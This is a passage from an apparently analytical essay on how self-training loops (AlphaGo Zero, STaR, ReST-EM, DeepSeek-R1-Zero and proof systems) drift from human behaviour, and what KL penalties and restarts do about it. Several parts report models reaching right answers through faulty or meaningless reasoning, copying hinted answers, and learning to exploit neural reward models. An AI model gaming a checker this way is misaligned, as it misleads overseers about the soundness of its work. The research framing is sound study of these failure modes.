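Another version, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and is rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat Master 89–11. This result doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games, because Master's hand-designed inputs may also have weakened its play.

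AlphaGo Zero didn't learn from human games, so it can't show how quickly the loop makes play less human-like. It does show where the loop leads when nothing keeps it near human play. DeepMind wanted this freedom. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) call the technique more powerful because it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

The freedom to depart from human play was harmless because Go has an unusually good selector. The rules define winning exactly, and the program's only purpose is to win, so a move no person would play can't do harm that the selector misses. The shop's selector rates customers' immediate satisfaction, so it could miss harm of other kinds.

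Master is the version most relevant to drift, since it began as an imitator and then went through many rounds. The table of move-prediction results in the AlphaGo Zero paper has no row for it, so the only evidence is descriptions of individual games. In *Innovations of AlphaGo* (April 2017), Baker and Fan wrote that AlphaGo, having originally trained on human data, knew the modern corner sequences and usually played them. They also described striking departures. In one game it placed six stones along the second line from the edge, which brings "only defeat" according to a Go saying. It also invaded corners early in the opening, against textbook advice, and left out exchanges that normally follow. Baker and Fan picked these examples for their novelty, so they don't show how often AlphaGo departed from human practice.

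### The measured distance from professionals

In their work on AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues took positions from professional games and measured how often a network's most probable move matched the professional's.

| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% |
| Self-trained, 20 blocks | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% |
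| Self-trained, 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% |

(A block is a group of layers, so the 40-block network is about twice as deep.) A typical position has roughly 250 legal moves, so a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. Self-play took the network from almost no agreement with professionals to within a few points of a network trained on human games. The human-trained network learned from KGS games and scored 60.4% on them, but six points lower on professional games. It would probably have done better on professional games if it had trained on them.

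The stronger self-trained network is also the more human-like of the two, even though the loop is supposed to lead away from human play. Many positions have one clearly best move, such as saving a large group of stones from capture. Professionals usually find these moves, so a network that gets better at finding them will agree with professionals more often. A stronger network will also reject more of the professionals' mistakes, which lowers agreement, but the first effect seems to have been larger between these two networks. The comparison can't show whether the extra size or the extra training was responsible.

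There is other evidence that skill alone produces some resemblance to people. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its internal representations, although it had never seen a human game. The self-trained Go networks were also better than the human-trained one at predicting who would win professional games, with mean squared errors of 0.177 and 0.180 against 0.207. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its table is clear.)

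Top-move accuracy is a weak measure of distance, however, because it ignores everything except the most probable move. Suppose 60% of professionals play move A in some position, nearly all the others play B, and one in 10,000 plays C. A network that gives 60% to A and 40% to B almost exactly matches the professionals, while one that gives the 40% to C instead is 3.3 nats away. Both rank A first, so both score 60% on that position. Even a perfect model of professionals would score below 100%, because professionals disagree with one another. Without knowing that model's score, it is hard to tell whether a gap of three points is large.

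The test also uses only positions from professional games, so it leaves out the other positions that AlphaGo Zero's own moves lead to, where it may play quite differently from any human.

The accuracy figures describe the raw network, but the program that beat everyone combined the network with a search. Playing its most probable move with no search, the 40-block network has an Elo rating of 3,055, close to that of the 2015 AlphaGo, which needed a search running on 176 graphics processors. With search, AlphaGo Zero reaches 5,185. If the Elo formula holds over so wide a gap, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Distillation captured much of the search's strength, but in play the program always added another strong round of selection, which the researchers left out when they measured the network's distance from people. A developer who tests a distilled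 model for drift and then deploys it with a search on top would make the same mistake of measuring the model without the search.

### Corner sequences found, used and dropped

The openings show more clearly how AlphaGo Zero's play changed relative to human play. Professionals know many joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that give both sides an acceptable result. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tracked how often these sequences appeared in self-play over the first three days of training.

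After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero chased captures greedily, as a human beginner does. By 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of which groups of stones can survive. It found five common human joseki (standard corner sequences) without having seen them. After 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was a form of 3-3 invasion that professionals also play. It later found a new variation and preferred that.

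Each sequence became more common while it did better than the alternatives the program had found so far, and less common once the program found something better. Very good replies rise and fall in the same way in the exact calculation for best-of-four. Someone who examined AlphaGo Zero's corners at 47 hours might have concluded that the loop was converging on professional play, but it later moved away from it.

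AlphaGo Zero also learned parts of the game in a different order from people. Beginners learn early about ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A program may therefore match professionals in difficult parts of the game and still lack something that beginners know.

### Move 37

The most famous departure from human play came from an earlier program, AlphaGo, in its second game against Lee Sedol. Its 37th move was so unusual that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, as Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place. In a post on Google's blog just after the match, DeepMind put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

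If the search would choose that move every time in that position, the move's density ratio is 10,000 and the KL divergence there is 9.2 nats. Getting that far would take seven or eight exact rounds of best-of-four, but a strong enough selector can leave typical human behaviour in one round. AlphaGo Lee resembled the 2016 design in most respects, so a single search over moves proposed by an imitator of people probably accounts for the whole divergence.

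The estimate deserves some caution. Fan Hui, the professional who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, says on Google Arts & Culture that it came from AlphaGo's own calculations. It is a model's estimate of how people play, for a kind of move so rare that the model has few examples to learn from. The same post gave odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him that game. People do play such moves. If nearly all of some 250 legal moves each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, players would still choose one of them about once in 40 turns. A strong search stands out because it can reliably find the one good move among them.

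The commentators' first reaction to move 37 also matters for any plan that relies on human overseers. A panel of professionals rating AlphaGo's proposed moves might well have rejected it. AlphaGo would then have lost a good move, but the same instinct would protect people against strange moves that were bad, and at the time the experts could not tell whether move 37 was good or bad.

### Human play changed too

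All these distances are measured as if the human distribution were fixed, but professionals began to learn from AlphaGo almost at once. By April 2017, Baker and Fan had cited an official game in which a professional tried AlphaGo's early corner invasion.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed rather little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

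After AlphaGo, players also tended to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues measured this by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the data. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, even though other moves had also improved.

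Players could have got these results by memorising the programs' moves, so the study checked for this in several ways. When the researchers excluded the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the rest still showed a similar improvement. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's line. Memorisation would help little in any of these cases, so players seem to have absorbed some of the reasoning behind the moves.

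One weakness is that a Go program defines "quality" here. Professionals had begun to study with similar programs, so a player who picked up a program's errors might also appear to improve. A judge no stronger than the players is not obviously better, because, as *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out, it cannot recognise when they have surpassed it. The evidence that AI caused the change is fairly good. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean Army players, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly while their peers did.

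*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) finds a much smaller effect. In 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the distribution of opening moves. But Beheim looks at the first two moves, which players mostly choose from a few familiar points near the corners. Professionals could keep those habits and still play differently from the fifth or tenth move on, where the other study finds much of the novelty.

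A program's distance from the human distribution is harder to interpret when that distribution changes. Suppose professionals chose some opening move once in 1,000 games before AlphaGo and once in ten games a few years later, and a program plays it every time. In that position, the program is 6.9 nats away from the older games but 2.3 nats away from the newer ones, although the program hasn't changed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in agreement between human players and a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, so this kind of shrinkage happens in practice.

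The quantilizer's bound has the same problem. The human level of harm is a reassuring baseline because people have long experience of acting as they do, but that experience doesn't cover new behavior they copy from the model. Copying seems to have improved Go players' play, but customer-service staff who adopt a model's false claims would raise the level of harm that the bound treats as normal. A developer can avoid this by measuring drift against human records from before the model's release.

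People can also be taught some of what the loop finds. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that help explain its plans. They kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did. In one of the resulting puzzles, most players would press an attack on the king, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

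Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles built on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

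Together, the four players went from finding 25% of AlphaZero's moves to finding 47%. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves in general. The experiment can't rule that out, because it had so few players and no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. It does suggest that people can understand some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, which would matter to an overseer who has to judge a model that has left the human distribution. But these were among the best chess players in the world, the researchers had chosen the concepts for being teachable, and the players still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves after seeing worked examples.

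## Self-taught reasoning: STaR, ReST-EM and later proof-writing systems

When language models solve mathematics problems, the selector in the loop can be a very simple program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key, without checking the reasoning the model wrote before it. These models learned from human text, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, they start with roughly human reasoning and can drift away from it.

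### One sum through two rounds of STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built such a loop, the Self-Taught Reasoner, around GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. It used thousands of questions with answers but only a handful of worked examples, which were put in the prompt for the model to imitate. In each round, the model writes a chain of reasoning and an answer for every question, and the loop keeps the chains that end in the right answer. Where the model fails, it tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and the loop keeps the new chain if it reaches that answer. Fine-tuning (further training) on all the kept chains then produces the model for the next round.

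Suppose one of the questions is 47 + 38, and the model writes out its working digit by digit.

| Round | Prompt | Working | Answer | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 + 38 | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 4 + 3 = 7 | 75 | No |
| 1 | 47 + 38, with 85 as a hint | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 85 | Yes |
| 2 | 47 + 38 | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 85 | Yes |

The loop deletes the hint before training, so the training example looks as if the model solved the sum without help. In round 2, the retrained model does solve it without help, and this new chain of reasoning goes into the next training set.

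Without the hint, the failure in round 1 would have produced no training example. GPT-J initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round with hints raised this to 32%. Without hints, it improved in stages, generally doing badly on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter.

### Why hinted chains come from a different distribution

Zelikman and colleagues write the distribution of unhinted chains as p(r | x) and that of hinted chains as p(r | x, y), where x is the question, r the reasoning and y the correct answer. If the second expression were the exact conditional probability under the base model, Bayes' rule would give

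$$p_0(r\,|\,x,y) = \frac{p_0(r\,|\,x)\;p_0(y\,|\,x,r)}{p_0(y\,|\,x)}.$$

This is the base model conditioned on reaching the right answer, the same distribution that an exact pass/fail filter produces. A hint would then be a way to apply the filter to hard questions with less compute.

But a model given the answer in its prompt doesn't sample from that distribution. A language model continues the text it is given, and people often follow a known answer with a justification, which may differ from the reasoning that would have found it. The hint also weakens the check, because the model can copy the answer from the prompt even when its working is wrong. In the example, a chain containing "4 + 3 = 8" would also pass.

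Suppose p_0 gets 47 + 38 right in 1 of 100 tries without a hint. An exact filter can then make a chain at most 100 times as likely. Suppose also that p_0 reaches 85 through the mistaken step "4 + 3 = 8" in only 1 of 100,000 tries without a hint, but in 1 of 5 tries with one. A model that learned to reproduce the hinted chains would make that mistake 20,000 times as often as p_0 does without a hint, far more than the filter's limit of 100 times.

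The experiments give some support to this worry. In the arithmetic task, wrong working was extremely likely to produce a wrong sum, but less so when the model had a hint. In another experiment, Zelikman and colleagues left some hints in the training prompts, and the model learned to end on the hinted answer regardless of its reasoning. Asked where a man might wait for his wife to arrive from France, it reasoned that people wait for flights at airports but concluded that he was at the train station. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, left hints out of their loop, ReST-EM, because adding them in preliminary tests produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

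### How much the loops improved, and when

STaR improved GPT-J on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt only | Trained to give answers without reasoning | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

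The best CommonsenseQA score is close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. On GSM8K, the loop ran for 36 rounds without hints and then ten more with them. The hints made little difference, perhaps because they added reasoning chains for only 0.5% of the training questions. Accuracy on adding numbers of up to five digits reached 89.5% after 16 rounds.

ReST-EM applied a similar loop to PaLM 2, a much larger family of Google models. The generator wrote 32 solutions to each competition mathematics problem in the MATH dataset and 64 programs for each coding exercise in APPS. The loop kept solutions with the right final answer and programs that passed every test, up to ten per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data.

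Most of the improvement came in the first round. On MATH, the largest model gained 6.3 percentage points in all, reaching 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS had only 2,342 training problems and accuracy on those problems kept rising.

Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human ones, even when Singh and colleagues compared one solution of each kind for the same 5,000 or so questions. They suggest that the model's own solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would write anyway. Developers may therefore want to replace human reasoning in the training data even when they have plenty of it.

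### What restarting from the original model limits

STaR and ReST-EM both fine-tune the original model in every round, instead of continuing from the previous round's model. Zelikman and colleagues do this to avoid overfitting, while Singh and colleagues do it to "minimize drift from the base model".

Restarting keeps changes to the weights from accumulating over rounds. For example, a round of training on mathematics might make the model curt with customers. Because the training data contain no replies to customers, restarting removes this change, although the next round may cause it again. If training instead continues from the previous round's weights, the model could become a little more curt each round. Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on coding problems. The resulting models did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a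 coding test outside the training set.

Restarting offers much less protection on the training problems, because the latest generator writes the next training set. If p_1 ends all its solutions with an odd phrase and still gets the answers right, the restarted model will learn the phrase from those solutions. With perfect distillation, the starting weights make no difference, since the new model matches its training data. A best-of-four loop that restarted from p_0 every time would still be 12.86 nats from p_0 after ten rounds.

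The protection also depends on how long each round of training lasts. STaR usually starts with 40 training steps and adds 20% in every round. By round 30 on GSM8K, it was training for 7,912 steps from the original weights, nearly 200 times as many as in round 1. Zelikman and colleagues then stopped increasing the number, but only because training was taking too long. A restart is therefore weaker protection than an anchor, whose penalty applies however long training lasts.

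### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues measured how often correct answers came from faulty reasoning. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, some with outcome feedback, which depends only on the final answer, and others with process feedback, which came from human-written solutions or human judgements of individual steps. For each version, annotators read solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly and marked the first major mistake in each solution, if any.

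One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, but such mistakes were common.

Each system in the table below generated 96 solutions per problem and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model that scored their steps. Some reward models were trained on human judgements of steps, and others only on whether the final answer was right.

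| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration on answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration on answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Expert iteration on answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
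| Human solutions | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Expert iteration on an answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then expert iteration on a step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two systems get about the same number of answers right, but the one that learned only from answers reasons badly much more often. Its error rate is 7.9%, against 4.8% for the other, if only mistakes marked by both annotators count, and 31.7% against 18.0% if any marked mistake counts. These figures are rough because the annotators disagreed a good deal.

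It is harder to tell whether the loop itself damaged the reasoning. An exact filter doesn't change the relative odds of the chains that pass, so the share of them with faulty reasoning should stay the same as in the starting model. The results for the versions trained on human solutions are consistent with this, since adding expert iteration on answers raised the rate only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a significant change. But the measurement is too noisy to exclude a modest effect. Uesato and colleagues give no starting rate for the model that had only examples in its prompt, so its 19.8% rate after expert iteration may be due as much to the starting model as to the loop.

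STaR provides clearer evidence of damage. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling reasoning chains more randomly to get more correct answers. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and in the arithmetic task the model learned to write meaningless working. The model then stopped improving.

The reward model trained on answer labels agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels themselves only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Using this reward model instead of the answer key in the loop cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human judgements of steps.

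They warn that mathematics is a favourable case, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other kinds of tasks, a bad step can help an output get selected, as the false claim about the van does with the shop's selector.

Multiple-choice questions are another unfavourable case. On CommonsenseQA, a blind guess among the five options is right 20% of the time. If GPT-J's initial score of 36.6% came from reasoning soundly on some questions and guessing on the rest, about 43% of the chains that passed the check would be guesses.

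An answer check also doesn't measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, describes STaR's gains in accuracy as often coming with a large loss of calibration.

### Proofs that a program can check

When a proof is written in Lean, the selector checks the reasoning too, so a proof that claims there are two days in a day would fail. But Lean doesn't check whether people can follow the proof. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that Seed-Prover, a system trained with reinforcement learning, wrote for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof is 4,357 lines long, 16 times as long as the informal version.

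ProofOptimizer is a model trained to shorten such proofs. In each round, it writes four candidate replacements for each of 145,000 proofs, and the loop keeps the shortest one that Lean accepts. The model trains on the replacements that are at least 20% shorter than the original, and the next round tries to shorten them further. Each round continues training the previous round's model.

Gu and colleagues compared three rounds of this loop with two rounds followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average reduction in length on two sets of competition problems, using either one attempt or the best of 32.

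| Training | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| 1 round | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| 2 rounds | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| 3 rounds | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| 2 rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved single attempts but reduced variety. On PutnamBench, it worsened the best result from 32 attempts, while a third round of expert iteration improved it. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so the result may not apply to training with one. ReST-EM also helped at every number of attempts tested, making the fine-tuned model more likely than the base model to solve a MATH problem.

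*HexIt* (Narayanan and Persson, 2026) also compared training on successful attempts with reinforcement learning. The task is to cut a solid shape into well-formed six-sided blocks, which takes over a hundred decisions. The first model learned from solutions the researchers had constructed by rule, so there was no human reference. Expert iteration, which trained the model to imitate its own accepted solutions, raised the share of large, difficult solids it could solve within 20 attempts from 20% to 36%.

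A smaller experiment tested three policy-gradient methods (PPO, GRPO and VinePPO) on the first model. These methods raise the probability of moves from attempts that went better than expected and lower it for the others. All three reduced the share of unfamiliar solids the model solved within 20 attempts, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Training only on successful attempts, weighted equally, left performance about the same.

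The comparison favours cloning less than it first appears to, because it used only 64 training solids and settings nobody had tuned for it, and did not include expert iteration on the same solids. The policy-gradient methods clearly failed in this setting, but cloning might not have helped at that scale either.

### Why later rounds add less

*OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) adapted a model that proved Olympiad-style theorems in Lean to work on optimisation, the mathematics of finding maxima and minima. Two rounds of expert iteration raised the model's success rate from 13% to 29%, or from 32% to 50% with a larger search budget. Here too, gains shrank after the first round.

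This looks like the exact calculation, in which a fixed pass/fail filter changes the generator once and then has no further effect. If that is the explanation, further training on the same solutions should add little, and any later gains should come from newly solved problems. Narayanan and Persson tested almost exactly this by training the round 1 model on round 1's solutions for four more rounds' worth of steps. Its score on validation solids rose only from 53.3% to 54.0%, while the full loop, which kept finding new solutions, reached 57.4%. They ran this control only once, and the gap between the two final scores is just short of statistical significance.

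The full loop also solved fewer new solids in each round. Li and colleagues likewise attribute their shrinking gains to the hard problems that remain. In both cases, the model has little left to learn from filtered solutions to problems it has already solved, and it rarely solves the others.

ReST-EM's results are only weakly consistent with this account. Fine-tuning once on three times the usual number of base-model solutions gave 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. Training on the base model's own passing solutions could therefore provide most of the benefit. The remaining 1.6 points might come from problems that only later generators could solve, or from chance, since Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

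The generator can keep changing after test accuracy plateaus. ReST-EM's accuracy on its training problems rose steadily with each round, even when test accuracy levelled off or fell.

The sampling method can also cause drift. ReST-EM draws solutions at a temperature of 0.7, which favours whatever the model already writes most often. In a single choice between two passing answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/0.7. With perfect distillation, odds of three to one would become 4.8 to one after one round and about 25 to one after three. The cap on repeated filtering assumes that the loop samples from the model's unaltered probabilities.

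ProofOptimizer, which keeps the shortest of four proofs, is another reason for caution. This selection is a form of best-of-n, so the exact calculation gives no reason to expect the generator to settle after one round. On miniF2F, single-attempt gains still shrank over the three rounds, from 15.8 to 11.7 to 3.9 percentage points. But there is a limit to how short a proof can get, and these were already about half their original length. On PutnamBench, where the proofs were longer and most of the length remained, the gains were 1.3, 1.7 and 1.3 points.

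### Did anyone measure closeness to human reasoning?

None of these papers measures the distance between the model's reasoning and human reasoning from round to round, either as a KL divergence or as a density ratio. Uesato and colleagues had annotators judge whether steps were correct, but a correct step may be one that no person would take.

Li and colleagues measured how well their starting model predicted different sets of Lean proofs. Its perplexity was 2.6 on proofs found by expert iteration, 2.9 on proofs from a real analysis textbook and 3.2 on proofs from a convex analysis textbook. Training directly on the textbook proofs made the model worse at proving theorems, much as human solutions had been less useful for PaLM 2. But language models had translated the textbooks into Lean, so these were not quite human proofs. The measurements also cover only the starting model, so they cannot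 show drift.

STaR has the most direct evidence. On GSM8K, Zelikman and colleagues counted the calculation steps in the model's solutions and in the human ones. The counts matched between 53% and 57% of the time throughout training, and where they differed, the model usually took fewer steps. The stable match rate is mildly reassuring, but solutions with the same number of steps can otherwise be completely different.

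Twenty crowdworkers also ranked explanations of CommonsenseQA answers, and were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to the human ones. This is weak evidence about how closely STaR's explanations resemble human ones. The human explanations also set a low standard. One version of the dataset they came from contains "Rivers flow trough valleys" more than 400 times.

Zelikman and colleagues noticed drift in the style of the model's reasoning but did not measure it. When they removed the worked examples from the prompt after the first round, later reasoning chains looked less and less like those examples. Keeping the examples in the prompt greatly reduced the drift.

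## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning that became hard to read

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran the loop for much longer than STaR's developers did, without worked examples to keep the style consistent, and the model's reasoning changed far more visibly. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek rewarded for correct answers and for following a simple output format. It became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning became hard to read. DeepSeek then built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, partly to make the reasoning readable again.

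Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues note in their supplement that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model's distribution, p_0, therefore imitated a mixture of people and other AI models, and already differed slightly from the human distribution.

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped this step for R1-Zero because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

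### Hundreds of small rounds

Reinforcement learning on checked answers is the same loop as STaR's, with many more and much smaller rounds. R1-Zero's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 outputs for each question and gives each one a reward r. Leaving aside the reward for format, r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each output with the rest of its group:

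$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one output is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

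Training adjusts the model p to increase the following quantity, averaged over questions:

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big].$$

Here ρ is an output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising ρ for good outputs and lowering it for bad ones increases the sum, but the clip removes any further gain once ρ leaves the range from 1−ε to 1+ε. D estimates the KL divergence from a reference model, and β weights this penalty. If s is the output's probability under the reference divided by its probability under p, then D is s − ln s − 1, which averages to KL(p || p_ref) over the model's own outputs.

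In each round, the model wrote 8,192 outputs, 16 for each of 512 questions. Training split these into 16 batches and updated the model once on each, and the updated model then wrote the outputs for the next round. The run lasted 10,400 updates, or 650 rounds, compared with two or three rounds for ReST-EM.

The selector was a program that compared final answers with a key or ran code against test cases. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to score the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such networks in long training runs. They also left out mathematical proofs, which were too hard to check. But DeepSeek's data for this kind of training included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random guess would pass between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

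### A penalty with a moving reference

The KL penalty in this objective did very little to keep R1-Zero near its base model, because its weight was only 0.001 and Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current generator every 400 updates. They explain that the generator can "diverge significantly" from its first reference over thousands of updates, and that they wanted to let it explore while keeping training stable.

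The penalty was very weak. With a fixed reference model and a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum can be solved exactly: the best possible model multiplies the odds of a correct output over a wrong one by e^(1/β), which is e^1,000 when β is 0.001. Even without a penalty, a pass/fail filter can make an output at most 1/a times as likely as it was under the reference model, where a is the share of the reference model's outputs that pass. The penalty would lower that limit noticeably only on problems that the reference model solves at most about once in e^1,000 tries.

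Refreshing the reference every 400 updates weakens the penalty further. With a fixed reference, the penalty would have grown as the generator drifted, but each refresh reset it to zero. The run contained 26 of these 400-update stretches. If each had reached its exact optimum, the final model would be the same as one trained against the original base model with a penalty 26 times weaker.

The clip doesn't limit the total drift either, because it compares the model only with the generator that produced the current outputs. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, ε was 10, so a good output could become eleven times as likely within one round before the clip had any effect.

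A real network can also go past the filter's 1/a cap, and nothing in R1-Zero's training reliably limited how far.

### How the model changed

The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote among its answers raised this to 86.7%. Human entrants averaged 37.8%. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in the MATH dataset, the model's accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

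Responses also grew steadily longer, although the model was not rewarded for length. Guo and colleagues suggest that the older method PPO might have limited this growth, because its penalty adds up over every token and so discourages long answers. Accuracy and length both jumped at update 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

Some of the extra text consisted of checking and backtracking. Three people chose a list of reflective words, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. Longer responses would raise the count even if the style stayed the same. Length alone is a weaker explanation for the change in "wait", which hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after update 8,000. In one much-quoted response,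 an intermediate version of the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

R1-Zero's reasoning was also often hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. Guo and colleagues think the mixing may come from the base model's training text, which is mostly in those two languages. That would explain why there was mixed text to select, but not why training made it more common. In a test on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, the languages became steadily more mixed as reinforcement learning went on.

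An exact pass/fail filter would increase the share of mixed-language solutions only if they passed more often than the others. They might pass more often if some steps are easier to express in one language than in the other. Language mixing could also have spread from one kind of problem to others, since the language of the reasoning did not affect the result from R1-Zero's checker.

### The repairs in R1 and what they cost

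To build R1, Guo and colleagues returned to the base model and first taught it to write readable reasoning. They sampled solutions from R1-Zero to thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, and a language model used these as examples for rewriting more. People then checked the results. The team fine-tuned the base model on this small set to produce a checkpoint called Dev1.

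Guo and colleagues then trained Dev1 with reinforcement learning to get Dev2, adding a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. They sampled many solutions from Dev2 and kept about 600,000 that were correct and had no mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again to get Dev3. A last stage of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, produced R1.

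| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese high-school olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
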